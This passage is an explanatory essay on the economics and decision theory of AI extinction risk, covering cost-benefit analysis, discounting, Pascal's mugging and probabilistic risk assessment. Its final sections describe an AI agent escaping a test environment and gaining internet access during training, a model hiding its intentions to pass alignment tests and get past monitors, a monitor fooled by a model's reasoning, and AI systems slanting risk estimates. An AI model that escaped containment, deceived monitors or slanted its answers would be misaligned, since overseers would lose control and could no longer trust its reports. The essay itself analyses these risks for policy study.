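4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the agency discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programmes therefore pass the cost-benefit test, with benefits exceeding costs by more than $200 billion. They still pass if the agency counts only Americans who are alive now. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

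The weak point is again the estimate of effectiveness. They defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to picture a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to agree that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a reasonable way to explain what is still a guess, and mostly a guess about pandemics, which account for over 90% of the itemised costs. Much of that spending would be worthwhile just to prevent another Covid-19.

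AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that money would be well spent if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% over the decade would only need to believe that $10 billion could remove a six-hundredth of that risk. It is hard to argue that a government should turn that down, unless the research would also speed up dangerous development. The calculation supports a $10 billion research budget much more firmly than it supports spending 8% of GDP.

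### Why governments and companies spend less

In his May 2026 lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh describes the problem as a gap between private and social benefit. Whoever pays to reduce the risk receives only a small part of what the reduction is worth. If a company with 5,000 employees releases a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, it imposes an expected loss of $3.4 trillion on Americans alone, but only $50 million of this falls on its own staff. The company might release the model for a profit of $1 billion even if nobody there is unusually reckless or ignorant.

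Competition makes this worse. Each laboratory expects its rivals to carry on regardless, and Jones points out that it can also tell itself it might be more careful than they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. In this model, once the market is large enough, the companies race even though building it has a negative expected value for them.

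The same gap explains why, as Leigh describes, companies have a weak incentive to build defences. Much of the benefit of a better safeguard goes to a company's rivals and to people who never pay for it. He compares this to inventing the rifle before the gun safe. Voters have little reason to study the problem, since no single vote will change the outcome, and officials may underestimate dangers that have no historical record.

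Governments also underspend on asteroid defence, where there is no race and the science is good. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calculated the value of a life implied by American spending on it. She assumed that about $3 billion had halved the chance of a devastating impact, which would save roughly 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. That comes to about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same period. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not do this work.

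Chevalier thinks free-riding between countries is part of the explanation. A government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but it can't prevent human extinction only for its own citizens. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counts only American lives ignores about 96% of the benefit. She warns that AI could be harder still, because a country that limits its own AI development gives others a commercial reason to speed up theirs.

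### Whether extinction is the sum of eight billion deaths

Low spending on asteroids could also mean that people don't regard extinction as eight billion times as bad as one death. Chevalier and Lashkari question whether economists can value preventing extinction by adding up individual lives, given that no one has measured what people would pay to prevent human extinction.

The value of a statistical life can be applied to a small chance of extinction, at least to each person's own risk of dying. A 0.1% chance that everyone dies is, for each person, a 0.1% chance of dying, however many others would die too. Some workers accept a risk of that size every year for higher pay, and economists have measured what people will pay to avoid small individual risks. The value doesn't apply to very large risks, because nobody could pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless they had $10 million.

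It is harder to decide whether the total should be adjusted because the deaths happen together. A 1% chance that all 8.2 billion people die has the same expected deaths as the certainty that 82 million random people die, and each person's risk is the same. But in the second case most people's children survive, and so do languages, institutions and unfinished work. Anyone who cares about these things should pay more to avoid the first. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to grieve, and a few philosophers doubt that it would be bad at all. By most people's values, adding up individual deaths probably understates how bad extinction would be, so objecting to this method gives little reason to spend less.

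### When a society would rather not build it

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A society could also ask whether to build it. Leigh's lecture gives the standard formula for social welfare, with one addition:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

In this formula, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it produces, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The added term, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers consumption for a few years, but extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, which removes all later wellbeing from the sum.

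Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar formula to compare two futures. In one, people do without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than they can, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, they build it, let it take over the main decisions, and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI kills everyone at the start. If W₀ is welfare without the AI and W₁ is welfare with AI that turns out well, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below

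p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The result depends above all on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number for risk aversion. If the number is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but if it is higher, wellbeing has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, in line with most of the studies they cite, and find that at this value a society should accept no more than a 0.28% risk of extinction.

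That threshold is less secure than it looks. Working backwards from their results, they seem to set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as if someone could live on roughly a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that money could ever bring, so there is almost nothing for AI to add. The last column of this table applies the same formula with consumption at 100 times the minimum:

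| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With consumption at 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A range from 0.001% to 64% is too wide for a government to use in deciding whether to allow superintelligence. But it does imply that someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still supports rapid development must think that enormous wealth would keep making people much better off, or that AI would bring something more valuable than wealth.

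Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop development. With risk aversion at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That would leave them with one-eighth of their consumption, but an economy growing by 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years, so they would reach the same level of consumption about seven years later.

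The people making the decision may not share the public's preferences. Growiec and Prettner observe that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make it, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk.

### The lives that AI might save

AI could offer things more valuable than wealth, most obviously longer life. A second car adds less to a rich person's life than the first, but an extra decade of good health may be worth as much to the rich as to anyone else. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI lowers death rates, a society can reasonably accept fairly large risks for it.

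These benefits belong in the calculation. If AI would prevent a tenth of the 60 million or so deaths each year, delaying it by a year would result in six million more deaths, about the number expected from a 0.07-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than that. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would need to lower the risk by more than about 0.7 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks that an extra year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or one point, should choose to wait even in that case.

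The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much bolder conclusion by considering only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary human mortality. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live could expect another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Judged by life expectancy alone, she should accept any chance of immediate death below 96%. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for discounting and progress in safety, and in them high probabilities of catastrophe are often still worth accepting.

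The conclusion depends on the thousand years, and no evidence comparable to a drug trial supports that figure. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides for herself, but a company that builds superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would rather have their 40 years and grandchildren who outlive them. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that he had left out other important factors. Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, called the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

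The medical benefits of AI are a serious argument against a long halt in its development, but a weak one against spending on safety, because most safety research doesn't delay a cancer drug. Specialised AI can also help find new medicines without being able to take over the world.

### Discounting and people not yet born

The calculations so far concern people alive today and dangers a decade or so away, so the discount rate makes only a modest difference. Over ten years, discounting at 7% a year halves a benefit, while discounting at 3% cuts it by about a quarter.

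Over centuries, the choice of discount rate changes the result by many orders of magnitude. At 5% a year, one life today counts as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. At 1%, it counts as much as about 145. Leigh points out that a 5% rate also makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of everyone now alive, which few people would accept. Discounting makes sense for money, because a dollar invested today will buy more later, but being born in 2500 will not make a person suffer less from an early death.

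A lower discount rate can justify taking more risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with risk aversion at 1, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 69%. A lower rate gives more weight both to what extinction would destroy and to the riches that AI could bring to later generations.

The result depends even more on whether the analysis counts people who might never be born. Leigh contrasts two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but it can't harm people who never come to exist. On the total view, it also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If another 100 billion would follow us, counting their lives equally makes extinction about 13 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now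 alive. Some estimates of the future population are far larger, so even a tiny probability of extinction could dominate the calculation, much as it can in Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about extreme risks.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not rely on the total view, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove a government that demanded such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and to add refuges and similar projects only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on the total view.

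That is plausible for pandemics, because the cheapest measures probably remove much of the risk and easily pass the ordinary test. It is less plausible for AI if the most important measures are expensive. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost Americans $10 trillion and lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the government counts only Americans alive today, the reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, and it should reject the pause. If counting future Americans as well makes the loss from extinction 13 times as large, the reduction is worth about $44 trillion, and the government should agree to the pause.

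## Whether expected value still guides choice when probabilities are tiny or unknown

If expected value counts enough future people, it can justify a $10 trillion pause in AI development that would almost certainly achieve nothing. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) cites an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. On that estimate, a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a quadrillion would save a billion lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, but few voters would agree to pay for it.

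Philosophers disagree about whether voters who reject an expected value calculation would be making a mistake or whether the method itself is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, of which expected value is the simplest form, as the prevailing account of rational choice. It lists four major challenges to the theory, including unbounded value and imprecise probabilities, both of which AI might raise.

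### Pascal's mugging

The best-known puzzle about tiny probabilities comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can name any number of victims. With a few symbols, he can write a number so large that it stays enormous when multiplied by any probability a sane person would give his threat. Anyone who decides only by expected deaths should therefore hand over the money.

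*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet 2,000 times over, and Pascal answers that the more a stranger promises, the less likely he is to pay. Then the mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

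Pascal's first answer suggests a way out. If the chance of payment always fell as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be worth the money. Yudkowsky doubted that it would fall so fast, because a bigger number barely complicates the mugger's story, and we normally consider simpler stories more probable. A commenter suggested that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and when the stakes are this high, a slight difference is enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would not question the result.

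*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't rely on magic. A stranger in a pub warns Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease. He says the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also developing a vaccine and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on, so buying him a pint could save humanity. Someone who accepts this reasoning would have to spend every waking moment asking which action is least likely to end the human race. Critics of work on extinction risk similarly fear that a tiny chance of a vast loss will outweigh everything else people care about.

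### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks even the tiniest chance of a large enough prize above any modest good that is certain. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for such theories. In his example, you can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or give it to speculative physics research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research. Wilkinson also finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

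A story in Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, helps explain why. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he offers a 99.8% chance of a hundred years. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only a thousandth, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

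To avoid this, you have to refuse a swap at some point, however much the devil adds to the prize, or else deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. A natural reason to refuse is that value has a ceiling, so beyond some point extra years hardly matter. But then the right choice today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because the more there were, the closer the world is to the ceiling and the less it is worth risking to add more happy lives. Wilkinson finds this dependence more absurd than fanaticism.

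Petra Kosonen points out that the standard axioms for expected utility require a ceiling on utility, so they don't support paying Bostrom's mugger if he can keep raising his offer. But she doubts that moral value has a ceiling, because if it did, saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than a nearly certain chance of saving any larger number.

These arguments show that every way of handling tiny probabilities gives strange results in some cases, which falls short of showing that we should pay the mugger. A government can leave the question open unless the probabilities it faces really are tiny.

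### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who don't do this will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason. His cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting tails on 51 coin tosses in a row. He lets other people choose a different cut-off, within reason. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768.

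Monton's main reason is that we only live once. People often defend expected value because it gives the best results on average over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance to average out. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so the results can average out across all of them. This reply works for separate gambles, such as donations to different medical trials, but not for extinction, which would happen to everyone at once and end the series.

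What a cut-off excludes also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is far above any of these cut-offs. But if we treat extinction in each hour as a separate outcome, each has a chance of about 1 in 9 million, and someone with Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off would ignore them all. A few more details, such as which AI system was responsible and what it did first, would bring each outcome below Monton's cut-off too. Kosonen calls this absurd, but nobody has found an obviously correct way to divide outcomes.

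One solution is to rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change the ranking, and extinction soon would probably not be at the very end, since some futures could be worse. However, in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen acknowledges that a trader could exploit anyone who follows this rule by getting them to pay for something they could have kept for free.

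Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, find a similar problem in the cut-offs below which risk analysts ignore a risk. A risk may look negligible to each town even though it is almost certain to kill someone in the country as a whole. With AI, if a regulator ignored any extinction risk below 1 in 5,000, and companies released 1,000 models that each carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be about 9.5%. To apply the cut-off to the total instead, the regulator would have to predict every later release.

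Lundgren and Stefánsson also imagine an official choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a minute chance of giving a child cancer. Under a strict cut-off, the two count as equally good, even though the safer one is plainly better. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that other risk researchers have defended cut-offs as useful in practice. Those researchers are surely right that nobody can analyse every remote possibility. But although saving an analyst's time is a reason to skip a calculation, it doesn't make the risk zero.

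### Whether AI is such a case

Charles Jones's baseline of a 1% risk from AI is 100 times Buffon's cut-off and about 20 trillion times Monton's. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is also far above both. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, and nobody calls this a case of Pascal's mugging. Some people do ignore a 1% risk. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, which he regards as a mistake.

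Anyone who compares concern about AI to Pascal's mugging has to show that the probability of extinction is tiny, and arguing that nobody knows the probability doesn't show that it is tiny. The case for action also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. For example, Shulman and Thornley's programmes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only Americans alive now.

The objection is stronger when applied to how much an action changes the risk, which is what matters for a decision. One person's action can change it very little. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If every dollar does equal work, a donor who gives $1,000 lowers it by about 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance that small, but Monton wouldn't. With 8.2 billion people alive, the donation still saves about 0.8 lives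 in expectation.

Kosonen answers with the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of success, and together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignored tiny chances, nobody would fire. The same reasoning applies to voters and donors. A government that pays for the whole $10 billion programme does not have this problem, because its chance of making the difference is larger, at 1 in 1,000.

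Some arguments about AI resemble the mugging. Someone who thought the risk was 1 in a quadrillion but wanted to spend trillions on it because of 10²⁴ possible descendants would be reasoning like the man who bought the pint. At such odds it is also very hard to know whether a measure would lower or raise the risk.

### When the argument itself might be wrong

A very low estimate might also be wrong. To allow for this, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use the formula that supported Huw Price's rule. In *Probing the Improbable*, they add the chance of a disaster X if the safety argument is sound (A) to its chance if the argument is flawed, weighting each by how likely that case is:

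P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

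The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its underlying theory is wrong, because its model doesn't fit the case, or because someone made a mistake in the arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. If an argument's theory, model and arithmetic each have a 99% chance of being right, the argument has only about a 97% chance of being sound.

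A second argument for the same conclusion can help a lot. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. Two reassuring arguments about AI are not independent if both assume people will always run the power stations, because both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

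The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is 95% if MIRI's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If they think the argument is 60% likely to be sound, their overall estimate should be 59%. An estimate of 10% falls by fewer percentage points, to 5.5%, if there is an even chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed and the risk would then be 1%.

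The formula therefore gives people who are nearly certain the most reason for doubt, whichever side they are on. It can't supply a reliable probability of extinction from AI, because someone still has to guess what the risk would be if the argument were wrong, without an argument to guide them.

### Losses without a limit

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe could be infinite even if the worst outcomes were very unlikely. He was writing about climate change, and he called the result the dismal theorem. Under its assumptions, there is no limit to how much a society should give up today to have a little more to live on in the future.

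The theorem requires a fat tail, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman thought this was hard to avoid, because we estimate the chance of extreme events from limited data, and uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary raises the probability we should give to extremes. The theorem also requires that the harm from each further loss grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The risk-aversion formulas that economists often use, including Growiec and Prettner's, have this property.

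If wellbeing is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, a fall to a tenth of today's consumption lowers wellbeing by 9, and a fall to a hundredth lowers it by 99. Suppose the first fall has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10,000, and so on without end. Each fall is ten times less likely than the one before and about ten times worse, so each adds roughly 0.01 to the expected loss, and the total is infinite.

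William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. People accept small risks of death for modest rewards. If they thought that losing everything was infinitely bad, they would instead spend all they had to remove even the most remote chance of it. Nordhaus also argued that governments can learn as the climate changes and adjust their policies before the worst happens. That is less reassuring for AI if a first failure could not be corrected.

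Weitzman knew that a limit on the possible loss would make the expected loss finite, although the result would then depend heavily on where the limit was. If we count only people alive today, extinction has such a limit: 8.2 billion deaths, which at $10 million each comes to $82 quadrillion. The theorem undermines the calculation only if we also count an unlimited number of future people, or fates that get worse without end. Even then it would be little use to a government. If releasing an AI system and delaying it both carried some chance of an infinite loss, both would have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation couldn't show which was better.

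### One decision under rival rules

Other decision rules need less information about probabilities. To compare them, suppose a company has built a powerful new AI system, and a government must decide whether to delay its release by a year. If the system is safe, it will prevent six million deaths a year. Officials can't agree which of three accounts is true. The numbers below are only illustrative.

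| If this account is true | Expected deaths if released now | Expected deaths if delayed a year |
|---|---|---|
| The system is harmless | 0 | 6 million |
| A year of safety research cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% | 820 million | 744 million |
| A less careful rival releases its own system first, and the risk rises from 2% to 3% | 164 million | 246 million |

Calculating expected value requires a probability for each account. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, delay is slightly better, with about 275 million expected deaths against 279 million for immediate release. If the last two are 25% each, immediate release is better, with 246 million against about 251 million for delay. Moving five percentage points from the second account to the third therefore reverses the decision, and no evidence could settle the probabilities that precisely.

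The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, doesn't require these probabilities. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would therefore limit it to cases where officials can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much.

Maximin gives no answer here if officials apply it to actual outcomes, because everyone could die whichever option they choose. They could instead compare expected deaths under the worst account for each option. That favours delay, with 744 million expected deaths against 820 million. But delay might fail Sunstein's test, because the six million deaths it involves, though far fewer than in an extinction, are still an enormous loss.

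Many treaties since the 1980s have included a precautionary principle. It calls for measures against a possible catastrophe even before scientists have fully established cause and effect (Boyer-Kassem 2017, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*). In 2014, Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a strict version for "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through the whole system. A gambler who keeps taking even a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything, so the average winnings don't matter. This version would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk.

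Under this rule, the government shouldn't allow the release until the company has shown that the system can't cause extinction, even if that takes far longer than a year. The argument about the gambler is sound for risks that people keep taking, but weaker for a single risk that might end the danger for good. People also have to agree on which risks could cause ruin. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops, which most biologists consider no more dangerous than other crops. Deciding who is right means judging how plausible the danger is, which is a judgement about probability.

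Sunstein's main objection to broad versions of the precautionary principle is that they can forbid every option. Releasing the system might kill everyone, but delay might let a more dangerous system come first, so the principle forbids both. Defenders answer that it should apply only to dangers supported by a certain amount of evidence. This rules out far-fetched fears, but it doesn't help much here, because there is good evidence both that AI models misbehave and that companies and countries are racing.

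Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that the precautionary principle is difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Almost everything a government does might change the chance of extinction very slightly. If the smallest increase outweighed every ordinary benefit, the government would have to ignore the benefits of schools and hospitals. A government that allows some trade-offs has to decide how large an increase is acceptable, which is close to using expected value again.

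Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed for problems such as long-term water supply, starts from the plans instead of the probabilities. Analysts test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and change it to work better in them. They often measure failure by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best possible result in the same future.

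In the example, releasing the system now has a maximum regret of 76 million deaths, which occurs if research would have helped. Delaying has a maximum regret of 82 million, which occurs if the rival goes first. Minimax regret therefore favours release, whereas maximin favoured delay from the same table.

An analyst at RAND would probably look for a better plan, because delay does badly only if a rival races ahead. The government could delay the release but let the company resume as soon as the government detected a rival racing. If this kept the risk in the third account to 2.1%, or about 172 million expected deaths, the maximum regret would fall from 82 million to about 8 million. The new plan would also have fewer expected deaths than either of the original options under both sets of probabilities, and its worst case would be as good as that of a full delay. Only the rule against ruin would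 still forbid it, because the company might resume before showing that its system was safe. Eli Lifland's proposal for an American pause is similar, and it would depend on the government detecting a racing rival in time.

Someone still has to choose which accounts go into the table. Leaving out the rival account makes delay look almost harmless. Adding a far-fetched account in which delay is certain to cause human extinction would reverse the maximin verdict, even if its chance of being true were 1 in a quadrillion. It would barely change the expected value, adding only about eight millionths of a death. So officials who use maximin or regret because they don't trust probabilities are more easily swayed by far-fetched threats than those who use expected value, unless they first decide which possibilities are too unlikely to include.

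## Whether AI catastrophe can be modelled and held below a limit

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s also lacked a usable probability of a severe accident, because no large commercial reactor had yet had one. They turned to probabilistic risk assessment, working from smaller failures, such as stuck valves and failed pumps, that happen often enough to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex system, and takes it as a model for work on AI.

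### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Suppose a reactor core overheats only if both its normal and backup cooling fail, and the backup fails if it loses either its pump or its power supply. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that have to happen together, and add the probabilities of two rare failures when either would be enough. If normal cooling fails once in ten years, and the pump and the power supply each fail 1 time in 1,000, the backup fails about 1 time in 500 and the core overheats about once in 5,000 years.

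An event tree starts from a first fault and works forward. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a closed test environment. Monitors detect the escape 90% of the time, and when they do, staff stop the agent before it does damage 80% of the time. Then 72% of escapes end harmlessly, staff act too late in 18%, and the other 10% go undetected.

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained limited internet access during training. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An event tree would have shown that stopping the job faster would help much more than noticing the problem faster. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

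The Reactor Safety Study put a reactor's chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Reactors worldwide have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 per year, or five times the estimate, although the study covered only two American plants. The nuclear industry could check the estimate against actual meltdowns because the world survived them.

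### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a single cause, such as a flood, defeats all three 5% of the time. The chance of a complete failure is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

which is about 50 times the 0.1% that simple multiplication would give. Improving the separate safeguards barely helps. If each failed only 1% of the time by itself, the total would still be 5.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would bring it down to 2.6%.

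OpenAI relies on four layers of defence. It trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files and networks the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does. Some of these layers are fairly independent, since a badly configured network doesn't affect the model's training. But if a model had learned to hide its intentions, that could let it both pass its alignment tests and get past the monitors. Anthropic's monitor failed in a similar way when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated.

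After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks on internet access at two independent layers. These protect well against a mistake in either layer, but less well against a system that can search both for flaws. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often one cause will disable several components at once, because they have decades of records of pumps and generators that failed together. AI companies have records for only a few years, mostly from models they have already replaced.

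### Adapting the method to AI

Unlike a reactor, a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never anticipated. They compare it to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

Their framework starts with a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would enable them. They consider harms the system could cause by being either good or bad at something. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically a factor of ten wide, and write down every assumption.

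Wide probability ranges reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If a path to catastrophe has three steps and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole path is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether the system had passed.

Malcolm Murray and others at the research group SaferAI start from specific scenarios, mostly cyberattacks. As Jackson and colleagues explain, this method multiplies the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that attackers complete every step and by the damage they do if they succeed. The modellers take baseline numbers from past attacks and ask experts how much each should change given an AI model's scores on hacking tests. A computer then draws many values from the experts' ranges to estimate a range for yearly damage.

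Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to three, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $43 million a year. No single factor rises by more than 60%, but the total more than quadruples because the factors are multiplied together.

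A Bayesian network is better at representing causes that several steps share. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on those that point to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is good at hacking. If it is, it succeeds at each of two steps in an attack 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. Each step then has a 31% chance of success overall, and someone who multiplied these would put the chance of a complete attack at just under 10%. The correct figure is

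0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1² ≈ 20%

because a model that manages the first step will probably manage the second. Most current models of AI risk assume independence anyway, and Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified.

Bayesian networks quickly become unwieldy as variables gain more causes. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and few experts could supply them. The arrows between variables also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

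### From misuse to extinction

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to the misuse of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but only part of the risk of losing control of AI. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of the steps attackers take, but nothing comparable exists for loss of control.

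Several of the workshop's concerns apply more strongly to extinction. Models cover only the scenarios that modellers choose to include, so many existing ones probably give a lower bound on the risk. They also describe the risk at one point in time, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Nobody can check a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened against past cases, as insurers can check a flood model against records of floods. Because suitable experts are scarce, some modellers ask language models to stand in for them. AI systems then help to estimate the risk from AI, and more capable ones might slant their answers.

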